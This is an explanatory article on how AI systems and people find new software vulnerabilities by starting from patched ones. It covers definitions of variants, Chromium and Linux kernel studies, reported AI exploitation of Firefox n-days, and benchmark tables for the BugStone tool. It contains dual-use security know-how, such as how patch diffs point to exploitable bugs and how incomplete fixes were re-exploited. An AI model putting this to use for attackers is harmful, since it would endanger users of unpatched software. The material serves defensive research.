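# Variant analysis by AI systems: finding new vulnerabilities from known ones, and what that shows about discovery ability

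## Known bugs, new bugs and the task between them

Variant analysis means starting from a security flaw that developers have already fixed and searching for others like it. Researchers and attackers have done this by hand for years, and AI systems now do it too. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that the company's Big Sleep system found its first flaw in real-world software, a memory error in the database engine SQLite, through such a search. The task lies between exploiting a flaw that is already public and finding one without any leads. A system that succeeds at it has done more than repeat a known attack, but it also had help, so its success has to be interpreted carefully as evidence of how well it would search without help.

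### Basic terms

The glossary entry *Software Vulnerability*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change intended to remove one. Most software projects record each change as a commit, which holds the change and a short message from its author. The change appears as a diff, a line-by-line listing of the code removed and added. Anyone can read the diff of a security patch in open-source software. When the source code is secret, an attacker can still work out much of what changed by comparing the old and new versions of the compiled program.

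An n-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug for anyone who wants to attack those systems. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists.

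The literature on AI systems repeatedly mentions two older techniques for finding vulnerabilities automatically, fuzzing and static analysis. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs, many of them malformed. The tester then watches for crashes. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for instance by finding every place where a program copies data without first checking its length. Both can miss bugs. *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers* (Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues) cites a figure that fuzzing covers only 29% of the code of Chromium, the browser underlying Google Chrome. Simple pattern searches work well on some classes of flaw, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in its overview of AI and the software vulnerability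 lifecycle that they often raise false alarms or miss real bugs.

A program can also corrupt its own memory without crashing, so a tester who watches only for crashes will miss the error. AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation, halts the program at the first invalid memory access, such as a write beyond the end of the space reserved for some data. LLVM's documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of a factor of two and states that the tool produces no false alarms. That makes it useful for grading AI systems, because a halt is evidence of a real memory error whatever the model claims.

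An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It reads some code, runs something, receives the output and chooses its next step. Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced Project Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, and gave their agent tools "designed to mimic the workflow of a human security researcher" (quoted in The Hacker News, *AI-Powered Vulnerability Research*, 2024).

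### One missing check, three tasks

Suppose an image viewer opens five file formats, A to E, and has a separate parser, the code that reads and interprets a file, for each. Every format allows a caption, and the file states the caption's length just before the caption. The viewer reserves 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the file states.

The parser for format A never checks that the stated length is 256 or less. If a file gives a length of 4,000, the viewer writes 3,744 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may gain control of the program. The missing check is the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the vulnerability possible, and the crash that a user sees is its effect.

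A developer fixes parser A by adding one line that rejects long captions, and publishes the commit. Parsers B, C and E already had this check, but parser D lacks it. The code that prints images has an unrelated flaw. It keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Nobody has noticed either flaw.

| | Exploiting the n-day | Seeded search | Open-ended discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the searcher has** | The commit that fixed parser A, and a machine still running the old version | The same commit, and the current code | The current code |
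| **What the searcher must work out** | Which file reaches the missing check, and how to turn the overrun into control of the program | What rule the fix enforces, and where else the code breaks it | Where to look, what could be wrong there, and whether anything is wrong at all |
| **What counts as success** | An attack that works on the old version and fails on the patched one | A file that triggers the overrun in parser D of the patched version | Any real vulnerability, whether in parser D, the printing code or elsewhere |

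In the seeded search, the flaw in parser A is the seed bug, and the commit that fixed it is the seed commit. The flaw in parser D is a variant, meaning a different vulnerability with the same root cause as the seed bug.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well models could exploit n-days in the Firefox browser. They used 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the public diff, the name of the affected component, the severity rating and two AddressSanitizer builds, one from before the fix and one from after. The researchers removed the maintainers' regression test for the fix and withheld the advisory and the original reporter's triggering input. An answer counted if it crashed the vulnerable build but not the patched one. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, crashed only the vulnerable build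 for 14 of the 18 patches and developed 8 of those crashes into exploits that ran arbitrary code.

That grading rule suits its purpose because it rules out unrelated crashes, but it would also reject a variant. A malicious file in format D crashes the viewer both before and after the fix to parser A, so the grader would mark it as a failure, even though it is the more valuable of the two discoveries. A test of n-day exploitation graded this way therefore cannot record success at variant analysis.

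Other tests that use known bugs give the model a different clue. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, agents mainly have to trigger a known bug, given a written description of it and the code. The same work also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete fixes, patches that blocked one way of triggering a bug but left another open. Work that starts from known bugs can therefore uncover new ones even when nobody set out to do variant analysis.

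In seeded search, the searcher has to understand the rule behind the line that changed. If a developer copied the caption code from parser A into parser D, a text search will find the flaw in seconds. If parser D reads its caption in a loop, one byte at a time, under different variable names, the two passages have no text in common, and the searcher has to recognize that both use a length supplied by the file without checking it. Google Project Zero's team gave its agent the message and diff of a recent commit and asked it to review the current code for related problems that might remain. The team judged this task a better fit for the language models of 2024 than open-ended research, because a past bug provides a concrete theory to start from. That theory can be wrong, as it would be if parser D did check the length.

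Results are harder to judge in variant analysis than with an n-day. A crash on the patched version proves that a flaw exists, but not that the flaw is a variant. For example, a searcher who starts from the commit for parser A but ends up crashing the printing code has found a real vulnerability with a different root cause. Someone has to compare the two bugs to establish whether they share a root cause.

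In open-ended discovery, the searcher has no commit to work from, and so no reason to read the caption code before the rest of the program. The target is also wider, because any real flaw counts and the searcher may settle for the easiest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and then exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. The reported finds include a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This is the developer's account of its own model, but the claim concerns finding unknown flaws, which goes well beyond turning published patches into attacks.

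Even open-ended discovery draws on general knowledge of past bugs. CSET observes that most security issues found each year follow known patterns and that new classes of vulnerability are rare. Any competent searcher, human or machine, who examines the image viewer already knows that parsers often use lengths without checking them. But the open-ended searcher doesn't know that this program's developers made that mistake in a particular parser last week.

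The three tasks also require different amounts of exploitation, which is a separate skill from finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the Firefox vulnerabilities that the company had reported to Mozilla. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced working exploits for only two of them. Mythos Preview's eight exploits show that this weakness shrank quickly. Anyone who claims that a model "found" something should still say whether the evidence is a crash or a working attack.

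### What "zero-day" does and does not measure

The flaw in parser D is a zero-day until someone tells the maintainers, even though a public commit led directly to it. NIST's glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack* defines such an attack as one on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. That definition depends on who knows about the bug, not on how hard it was to find.

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 41 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2022, and classed 17 of them as variants of publicly known vulnerabilities. It uses "variant" broadly, to include bugs that remained after failed fixes or returned when fixes were undone. One was a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. The count covers only detected attacks, so the true share of variants could be higher or lower.

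A bug can also serve attackers as a zero-day for months after it becomes public. In July 2022, a researcher told Android's security team about a flaw in the driver for ARM's Mali graphics chips. ARM released a fix in October, Google found attackers using the flaw in November, and Android did not ship the fix until April 2023. The delay left phone owners without a patch but did not change how hard the bug was to find. Google describes such cases as n-days that function as zero-days.

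Variants are not always easy to find. Zheng and colleagues identified 32 variants among 252 reports of memory errors in Chromium. These variants had survived in the code for more than three years on average, compared with 347 days for the other bugs. A known bug can therefore lead to a flaw that many capable people have overlooked.

This matters to people who assess the cyber abilities of AI models because their thresholds use the term "zero-day". A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if, among other routes, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI also describes the lower level, High, partly in terms of zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, as reported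 in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

Those descriptions specify the result and the absence of human help, but not what the model starts from. Any script can collect public commits, so an automated system could in principle read each new patch, search for variants of the bug and build up a stock of zero-days with no person involved. The same system might find little in a program whose maintainers had already found the variants themselves. An assessor cannot fill this gap by comparing scores from existing tests. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of cyber benchmarks, cautions that the benchmarks do not form a common scale.

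The difference also affects defence. Google calls a patch comprehensive when it applies the fix everywhere the code needs it. Comprehensive patching would remove much of what AI systems could find if they work mainly by following up old vulnerabilities, but much less if they find new ones just as readily without a lead.

This leaves two questions. The first is how much work the seed, the commit for parser A, saves in finding the flaw in parser D. The second is what success with a seed proves. A searcher who used that commit to find the flaw in parser D may or may not be able to find the flaw in the printing code, which no commit points to.

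## What makes one bug a variant of another

Parsers A and D are both missing a length check, and anyone who compares the two bugs will recognize the same mistake. Real pairs of bugs are often less alike, and researchers disagree about how alike two bugs must be before one counts as a variant of the other. The threshold they choose affects how common variants appear to be and how much credit a searcher deserves for finding one.

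### Three definitions

Zheng and colleagues, who built a variant-search tool called GRAPE, define variants as bugs that "share the same root cause as a previously fixed bug" and remain in the codebase. But a root cause can be described at several levels. Parser A's could be that the caption code lacks a check against 256 bytes, that the program trusts a length stated in a file, or that every parser has its own copying code instead of one safe routine. The first description covers parser D and little else. The second includes any other field whose length the viewer fails to check, and the third includes mistakes unrelated to length.

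Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, avoid part of this problem by defining "recurring pattern bugs" as similar errors that come from misusing the same API, piece of code or code pattern. An API is a set of functions that one part of a program offers to the rest. Their main example comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a macro named create_singlethread_workqueue sets up a queue for background work. When memory runs short, the macro returns an empty address, and a caller that uses the address without checking it can crash. The kernel calls this macro in more than 197 places, and Wu and colleagues found 16 separate fixes for callers that lacked the check.

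The root cause is harder to place for another kernel function, which raises a counter even when it fails. Similar functions raise the counter only on success, so programmers who expect that behaviour forget to lower it after a failure. Earlier researchers traced more than ninety bugs to this function. The root cause could be a separate mistake by each caller or a single mistake in the function's design. The choice doesn't matter under the definition by Wu and colleagues, because all the bugs involve the same function.

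Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, study software for training and running AI models. Many projects in this field implement the same feature independently, so two of them can have the same flaw without sharing any code. They therefore define a variant by the path an attacker's data takes through the program, from the source, where it enters, to the sink, the dangerous operation it finally reaches. A variant has the same types of source and sink as the seed bug. Its implementation differs, but the path preserves the seed bug's "trigger semantics", which include the condition that sets off the bug, the way the data travels and the missing safeguard.

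Dong and colleagues give an example that starts with LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training language models. A user could tell it where to find an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and it loaded that file with a function that can run code hidden inside. They found a counterpart in another training tool, ms-swift. Its web interface puts the adapter's location into a command that the operating system runs, and that command loads the file. The entry point, the dangerous function and the missing safeguard match. But a program that traced only direct function calls from the user's input to the dangerous function would miss the flaw in ms-swift, because the path runs through a separate command.

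Applied to the image viewer, the definitions give different answers:

| Bug to compare with parser A's | Same root cause (Zheng and colleagues) | Same misused code (Wu and colleagues) | Same trigger semantics (Dong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser D, which copies the caption one byte at a time | Variant | Variant, if a missing length check counts as a code pattern | Variant |
| The same missing check in a rival company's viewer | Not a variant on a literal reading, because the bug is in another codebase | Variant, on the same condition | Variant |
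| Update code in the same viewer that trusts a length sent by a server | Depends on how broadly one describes the root cause | Depends on how broadly one describes the pattern | Probably not, because the data enters from a different kind of source |

The definitions also differ on the Linux macro. Its callers crash because memory has run out, and no attacker's data travels from a source to a sink. The crashes are recurring pattern bugs and plausibly share a root cause, but they don't fit the attack-path definition. Wu and colleagues look for all kinds of bugs, including memory leaks and performance problems, while Dong and colleagues look only for vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the attack-path definition also excludes exact copies, because it requires the implementation to differ, although the paper's own discussion treats copied flaws as one kind of variant.

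### Four kinds of variant in Chromium

Zheng and colleagues sorted 32 variants from Chromium's bug reports by what connects each one to the earlier bug. Many of their examples are use-after-free bugs, like the flaw in the image viewer's printing code. These bugs have two parts, a call that destroys an object and later code that still uses it. In Chromium's PDF reader, for instance, the code that saves a list box calls a function to update the user's selection. That call can run an attacker's script embedded in the PDF, and the script can destroy the list box. The saving code then reads from the destroyed list box. Chromium's developers fixed this by adding a check after the call that the list box still exists.

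The simplest kind of variant is a code clone, where a programmer has copied the vulnerable code to another place. One line in Chromium's style-sheet code split text into tokens and kept a pointer to a buffer that the program had already destroyed. The same line appeared elsewhere and caused the same bug. A text search is enough to find clones, but only two of the 32 variants were clones.

Eleven variants had a similar caller, meaning that the buggy function has a sibling that does the same job for a different case. Parser D is a variant of this kind. In Chromium, developers fixed a method in one part of the JavaScript engine's compiler, and a later report showed that a similar method in another part had the same type of flaw. The PDF reader's combo box likewise lacked the check that developers had added to the list box. To find such variants, a searcher looks for functions and classes with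 related names and purposes.

Thirteen had the same callee, the function that the buggy code calls. In bugs of this kind, what goes wrong after the dangerous call differs. In one Chromium bug, a call to a function named Resolve could destroy an object before a call to Init, and developers fixed it by swapping the two calls. A later report showed that the code following Init could still use the object after Resolve had destroyed it. A text search is of little use here because searching for the function's name returns far too many harmless calls, and searching for the original order of calls misses the new bug.

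The remaining kind, with nine reports, is the same callee chain. The program reaches the same dangerous function through a different series of calls, so a check that developers added on one route does not protect the other. For example, one Chromium function could destroy the canvas a web page draws on. Developers dealt with a bug in which a drawing class called that function indirectly, and a later report described a bug that reached it through another function, WillDraw.

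These kinds overlap, so the 32 bugs have 35 labels in total. In one case that GRAPE found later, developers had fixed a window-handling function for Linux but not the identical function for Lacros, an experimental Google system. Zheng and colleagues class this as a similar caller, although a clone search would have found the unfixed one. They say that their four kinds are not exhaustive and describe Chromium's reports at the time of the study.

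The definition by Wu and colleagues fits same-callee bugs best, since they all misuse one function. It fits similar callers less well, because those variants may have no function in common and be alike only in omitting the same check. The kinds also differ in how often people find them. After developers discovered the style-sheet bug in May 2024, they and outside researchers searched for two weeks and found only clones. GRAPE found a callee-chain variant five months later.

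### Incomplete fixes, reintroduced bugs and other projects

Suppose the image viewer's developer had rejected long captions only in files marked as version 2 of format A. A version 1 file with a long caption would still overrun the memory in parser A. This fix is incomplete because the original mistake remains in parser A. Parser D contains a second mistake, which would remain even if the developer had fully repaired parser A. Google calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of the bug it addresses, and complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A thorough repair of parser A alone would be correct but not comprehensive, because it would leave the mistake in parser D.

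Real patches can fail in both ways at once. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes a series of bugs in the old JavaScript engine of Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The engine's garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, failed to track certain variables, so a script could keep using them after their memory had been reclaimed. In September 2019 defenders caught attackers exploiting this through the list of arguments passed to a sorting function. The original demonstration still worked after Microsoft's first patch. A second patch in November fixed this and also closed a variant that used a different function. In January 2020 attackers were exploiting the sorting function again, this time by referring to an argument by its name instead of its position in the list, which Stone shows took only a few lines of changes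 to the attack script.

The distinction is even less clear when developers fix a dangerous function by adding a check at each place that calls it. If they miss a caller, the remaining bug can be seen as either a second mistake in that caller or the original mistake in the function. Zheng and colleagues present several of the bugs GRAPE found as new variants and, in the same figures, as incomplete fixes of earlier bugs.

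A reintroduced bug, like WebKit's from 2013, is simpler. A later change has undone a working fix, so the bug is the original mistake rather than a second one of the same type elsewhere in the code. A Windows flaw known as PetitPotam came back in the same way. A searcher could find such a bug by running the old attack against each new version, without understanding the root cause. Stone (2022) counts reintroduced bugs as variants and recommends regression tests, which check that old bugs stay fixed, alongside more comprehensive patches. Counting them as variants suits a study of what defenders could have prevented better than a study of searching skill, because rerunning an old attack takes almost no skill.

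Cross-project variants range from copied code to separate programs with the same flaw. Microsoft's Azure Data Studio began as a fork of the code editor VSCode, a copy that was then developed separately. The same two lines contained a flaw in both programs. Apple and Microsoft had each forked Adobe's font software more than twenty years before Stone compared their bugs. In 2014 a researcher reported that one font instruction in Microsoft's version did not handle a negative number of arguments. Six years later attackers exploited the same omission in a different instruction in Apple's version. Stone has little doubt that studying Microsoft's fix would have helped find Apple's bug, but also doubts that anyone could have expected Apple to pick up the patch. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift have a similar purpose but implement the flawed feature differently, so only a definition of a variant that ignores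 the code itself easily connects their bugs.

### Hard cases

Two bugs may belong to the same general class and have nothing else in common. Security researchers use a catalogue of these classes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which includes use-after-free. Dong and colleagues state that the description of a seed bug must be narrower than a CWE class. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) illustrates why. It covers 58 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using, 17 of them use-after-free bugs, and finds that all 58 resembled earlier vulnerabilities in some way. If sharing a class were enough to make a bug a variant, nearly every vulnerability would be one, and the term would no longer distinguish seeded search from general experience.

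The definition by Wu and colleagues comes close to this limit when the misused function is very common. Their examples include strncpy, a widely used standard function for copying text. They group together overflow fixes in an experimental driver, media device code and a network file system. The rule connecting these bugs, to avoid an unsafe copying function, gives a searcher little more information than the name of a weakness class would.

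FreeType, a library that draws fonts, is the opposite case, with two different mistakes in one function. The function loads images embedded in a font and calculates how much memory each needs. In 2014 a researcher reported that the calculated size could be too large for the variable that held it, so the program reserved too little memory. Developers added a limit on the image's width and height. In 2020 attackers exploited the second mistake. The function shortened the width and height from 32 bits to 16 before calculating the size, so a width of 65,537 became 1, but it used the full numbers when copying the image. The 2014 limit didn't help because the function applied it to the shortened numbers.

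Stone counts the second bug as a variant because checking the original numbers in 2014 would have stopped both. The arithmetic errors differ, since one is an overflow and the other a truncation, but they count as the same mistake if the root cause is that the function uses an image's stated dimensions before checking them. A practical test is whether one well-placed fix would have removed both bugs. That test works here but fails for parsers A and D, which are obvious variants even though each needs its own fix. In a similar pair of bugs from Chromium's graphics library, developers had protected an addition but not the multiplication after it in one place, and the multiplication but not the addition in the other. Zheng and colleagues class this pair as variants with the same callee chain.

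People studying a known bug also come across unrelated ones. Stone describes three flaws in Chrome's code for playing copy-protected media on Android. Two are essentially the same bug, in which the program keeps a pointer to an object it may already have destroyed. In the third, the program could register one component twice and later remove only one of the entries. Stone accepts that one could argue this isn't a variant, but sees it as an early sign that the code managed object lifetimes badly.

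A search that starts from a known bug often finds neighbours of this sort. Stone's broad definition of variant analysis includes auditing the component that contained the original bug more closely, and changing a fuzzer that had missed it. In such an audit, the searcher uses the known bug only to choose where to look, and can find any kind of flaw there.

In their Chromium survey, Zheng and colleagues classify bugs partly by how they were found. They call a bug "distinct" if its finder came upon it independently, even if someone later linked it to a fixed bug. A "variant" has the same pattern as an earlier bug, and its finder used knowledge of that pattern. By this rule, the flaw in parser D is a variant if someone finds it after reading the commit for parser A, but a distinct bug if a fuzzer happens to crash parser D.

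A flaw in Apple's operating systems shows the difficulty. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi found it in December 2020 through variant analysis of a bug that attackers had already used, and they presented it at a conference in April 2021. Attackers exploited the same flaw in 2021 with the technique from the presentation. Stone calls it a close variant of the earlier bug. Under the Chromium survey's rule, it was a variant when Wang and Chi found it. Whether it was also a variant for the attackers would depend on whether they learned of it from the talk, worked from the earlier bug, or found it independently of both, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

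How two bugs are related and what information the searcher had are separate facts, and both are worth recording when judging the searcher's ability. Comparing the code can show how the bugs are related, at least in clear cases, but establishing what information the searcher had requires a record of the search.

### How common variants are

Published figures for the share of vulnerabilities that are variants range from 13% to 50%:

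| Vulnerabilities examined | Number | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days caught in use, 2020 (Stone) | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Zero-days caught in use, 1 January to 15 June 2022 (Stone) | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| Zero-days caught in use, all of 2022 (Google) | 41 | 17 | 41% |
| Memory errors in Chromium, October 2023 to October 2024 (Zheng and colleagues) | 252 | 32 | 13% |

For the Chromium figure, Zheng and colleagues collected reports that had earned a reward, since a reward indicates that the bug mattered for security. They excluded internal reports and those from Google's automated fuzzing service, then removed duplicates by hand. Of the remaining 342 reports, 252 concerned memory errors, 71 concerned logic errors and 19 described ways around Chromium's defences. They looked for variants only among the 252 memory errors. In their introduction, they put the frequency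 of variants at about 10%, which matches 32 variants out of all 342 reports and so counts the other 90 as non-variants.

The exclusions push the share of variants in opposite directions. Developers who patch a bug may search for related ones themselves, and leaving out their internal reports lowers the share by removing those variants. Leaving out the automated fuzzing reports raises it by removing many bugs that nobody found by studying an earlier one. The count also omits related bugs whose finders worked independently, because the survey classifies those as distinct. The 32 variants are also not independent of one another. One overflow in the graphics code led to a run of four reports in August and September 2024, so a few bugs that each lead to several variants in a single year could change the total noticeably.

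Zheng and colleagues write in their survey that variants take 2.26 times longer to detect than distinct bugs. They report an average of 347 days for distinct bugs and over three years for variants. These figures are consistent only if "2.26 times longer" means 2.26 times 347 days added to the original 347, which makes 1,131 days, or about 3.26 times as long. Multiplying 347 days by 2.26 gives only 784 days, little more than two years.

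Zheng and colleagues infer from the longer survival of variants that these bugs are much harder to detect. The researchers' sorting method could produce part of the gap in survival time. A bug counts as a variant only if someone found it after an earlier one, so when a programmer makes the same mistake in two places on the same day, the one found later is the variant and has always survived longer. Distinct bugs also include errors in new code that outside researchers catch within weeks. Long survival alone doesn't show how hard variants would have been to find for someone who looked in the right place.

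The figures for attacks cover only zero-days that attackers used and defenders caught. In the 2022 review, 17 of that year's 41 zero-days were variants. Zheng and colleagues overgeneralize when they cite the review for a statement that over 40% of all discovered zero-days are variants. Eight of the 17 followed bugs that attackers had already been caught using in 2020 or 2021. Attackers have a particular reason to look for such variants, because they can often reuse the rest of the attack. In the Internet Explorer series, the same group used one exploitation method four times.

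Detection may also favour variants, because defenders more easily recognize attacks that resemble earlier ones. Stone asks whether familiar patterns dominate the record "because that's what we know how to detect". Attacks that use new kinds of bug may be going unnoticed, which would make the true share of variants lower than the recorded share.

The rise from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022 is weak evidence of a trend, because four more variants among the 24 zero-days of 2020 would have removed the difference. Google suggests that defenders may have become better at recognizing variants or at catching attacks that use them, that attackers may have been using more variants, or that developers may have been patching less thoroughly. It considers a combination likely.

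The 2022 share also depends on a broad definition of "variant." Two of the 17 were reintroduced bugs. Stone traces at least three more, in Windows, Chromium and Apple's iOS, to patches that had not fully fixed the original bug. Without these five, the share falls to 12 of 41, or 29%, and a closer look at the remaining 12 might lower it further.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for 15 of the 41 zero-days in 2022 and 7 of the 17 variants, but for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025. Almost half of the 2025 zero-days affected business software and equipment, where the share of variants may be quite different, so the 2022 share is a poor guide to current attacks.

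## What a seed bug tells the searcher

The commit that fixed parser A points a searcher to the caption code, shows what the developer did wrong there, and confirms that the maintainers thought the mistake worth fixing. These clues shorten different steps of a search, and a searcher can have some without the others. How much credit a searcher deserves for finding the flaw in parser D depends on which clues they had.

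### Five kinds of help

| Help | In the image viewer | Step it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | The caption code in each parser | Choosing which code to read |
| Which rule the code broke | Compare a length stated in a file with the space available before copying | Judging whether a piece of code is faulty |
| An input that reaches the code | A format A file with a 4,000-byte caption | Making the program run the suspect code |
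| A way to recognize success | A write past the end of the caption's memory | Confirming that the flaw is real |
| Proof that maintainers treat this kind of flaw as a security problem | A security advisory for parser A | Deciding whether a flaw is worth pursuing and reporting |

A seed bug can greatly reduce how much code a searcher has to read. Suppose the image viewer has 20,000 functions and only two remaining flaws, one in parser D and one in the printing code. Without a seed, the searcher has to look through all the functions, of which one in 10,000 is faulty. A searcher who has read the commit for parser A can start with the caption code of the four other parsers, and one of those four is faulty.

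Kim, Pan and Whitehead (2006) point out in *Memories of Bug Fixes* that a bug fix records both the faulty code and the corrected code. The searcher can compare the two to work out which rule the faulty code broke, but still has to decide how broadly to state that rule.

Often only part of the triggering input can be reused. The viewer picks a parser by the file's format, so the file that crashed parser A never reaches parser D. The searcher has to build a valid file in format D and put a long caption in it. Sometimes much more is reusable, as when the attackers reused their Internet Explorer script in 2020.

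Knowing how to recognize success matters most for flaws with visible symptoms. Anyone who has studied parser A knows to compile the viewer with AddressSanitizer and watch for an overrun. AddressSanitizer would not report a flaw that only wastes memory, so the searcher would need another way to confirm it.

An advisory or a reward for the original report shows that the maintainers regard a malicious image file as a real threat. Without that evidence, a searcher can spend days on a crash that the maintainers then dismiss as harmless.

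Experiments that start from known bugs can differ widely in which kinds of help they supply. In their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues supplied every kind except the triggering input. A rumour that some program has a flaw supplies only a vague form of the first kind.

### BugStone: from one fix to every similar call

Wu and colleagues built a system called BugStone that relies mainly on the first two kinds of help, the location and the rule. Their worked example is again the Linux macro create_singlethread_workqueue. BugStone starts from a 2016 commit that added the missing check to one caller, a driver for network hardware, and works in four steps:

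1. It strips irrelevant details such as headers and web links from the commit, then adds the whole function around the changed lines. A diff shows only a few lines of context, and the cause of a bug can be dozens of lines away. Wu and colleagues call the result a seed patch.
2. A language model turns the seed patch into a one-sentence rule. Here the rule is that the macro can return an empty address, so the caller must check the result before using it.
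3. A static analyser finds every place in the kernel that calls the macro, 197 in all, and extracts the function around each call.
4. A language model receives the rule and one of these functions at a time, and answers whether the function breaks the rule.

Reviewers then check the functions that the model flagged. In this example, the model flagged 10, and reviewers found four real violations, three of them similar to the original bug. Precision, the share of reports that are real, was 40%. The example gives no count of faulty calls among the 187 that the model passed, so the model's recall, the share of real violations it caught, is unknown.

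In the second step, a rule that is too abstract flags too much code, and one that is too detailed fits only the original bug. Wu and colleagues want each rule to name the function that programmers misuse, the handling it needs, the damage that results if that handling is missing, and any limits on where the rule applies.

The third step works because every call contains the same name. This approach suits the same-callee variants in Chromium, but it would not find parser D if D's caption loop calls none of the functions that parser A calls. BugStone also examines one function at a time, so it cannot handle a use-after-free bug that spans several functions.

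### How much the seed patch and the rule help

To test the fourth step, Wu and colleagues collected 1,910 kernel patches by researchers who had published 23 earlier papers on finding Linux bugs. They sorted 850 of these patches into 80 patterns, each with at least two fixes. They used one fix from each pattern as the seed, which left 770. They gave the model the function from each remaining fix twice, before and after the fix, for 1,540 judgements in total.

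They report precision, recall and pairwise accuracy. A model earns credit for a pair only if it calls the old version faulty and the new version sound, so random guessing scores 25%. They compared six models with six prompts, and the pairwise accuracies were:

| Model | No clue | Seed patch | Expert's rule | Model's rule | Model's rule, no request for reasoning | Model's rule and seed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
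| gpt-4.1-nano | 20.0% | 50.9% | 67.7% | 70.1% | 23.7% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.3-8b | 16.8% | 39.0% | 57.9% | 52.5% | 14.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 22.0% | 62.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 7.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama-4 | 17.3% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 79.1% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29.1% | 71.9% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| o4-mini | 37.3% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

The seed patch alone raised pairwise accuracy by 22 to 47 percentage points compared with no clue. Replacing the patch with the model's one-sentence rule added another 5 to 19 points. o4-mini, the most accurate model, gained the least from this change, which suggests that stronger models extract more of the rule from the patch on their own.

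Once a model had the rule, adding the seed patch helped little. It improved o4-mini by one point, made no difference for Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Llama-3.3-70b, and lowered Llama-4 by two points. It also made the average input more than two and a half times as long. With the patch, gpt-4.1-nano's recall fell from 85.3% to 68.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to extra detail that distracts the model.

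Every model except Llama-3.3-8b did better with the model's rule than with the expert's. The three weakest models also needed an instruction to reason line by line, and without it they did worse than random guessing.

Wu and colleagues chose Llama-4 for large-scale use because it was cheap and nearly as accurate as the best models. With the rule alone, it reached 92.2% precision, 85.8% recall and 79.1% pairwise accuracy. With no clue, its recall was already 83.4%, but its precision was only 53.5%, little better than if it had called every function faulty. Since exactly half the functions in the test were sound, these figures imply that Llama-4 wrongly flagged about 72% of the sound functions without a clue and 7% with the rule. The rule mainly reduced these false alarms and barely improved detection of faulty code.

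The comparison with no clue puts models at a disadvantage in two ways. A corrected function may contain some other bug, and a model that reports it loses credit for the pair. The no-clue prompt also asks whether the code violates "the coding rule" without supplying a rule. But the task is easier than unaided discovery because the model is given the right function and doesn't have to find it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do unaided.

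### BugStone on the whole Linux kernel

Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the kernel. People had done much of the work of producing these rules. The researchers extracted 119 while reading the 1,910 patches and distilled 34 more from groups of similar fixes among 1.06 million other commits, but 18 of those 34 were duplicates. The kernel run therefore mostly tests BugStone's third and fourth steps.

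The static analyser found 148,664 pieces of code to check, and Llama-4 flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged pieces and confirmed 246 violations, a precision of 61.5%. If the sample is representative, the flagged code contains about 13,900 real violations.

Many of these are not vulnerabilities. Of the 246, 80 leak memory or other resources, 85 mishandle data types, such as by storing a number in a variable too small to hold it, 22 risk using an invalid address, and 59 cause miscellaneous problems, including slow performance. Some confirmed violations are harmless. Many functions that run while a kernel module starts up ignore errors on purpose. Maintainers told the researchers that a failure that early is unlikely and that the module would just exit.

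The reviewers also found that other developers had already proposed fixes for several of the same problems, but maintainers had not accepted them. One reason was a policy of patching only bugs that someone can trigger in a running system. Maintainers who accepted a fix in one place may therefore not want the same fix elsewhere. BugStone's reports come without a triggering input, so someone still has to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code.

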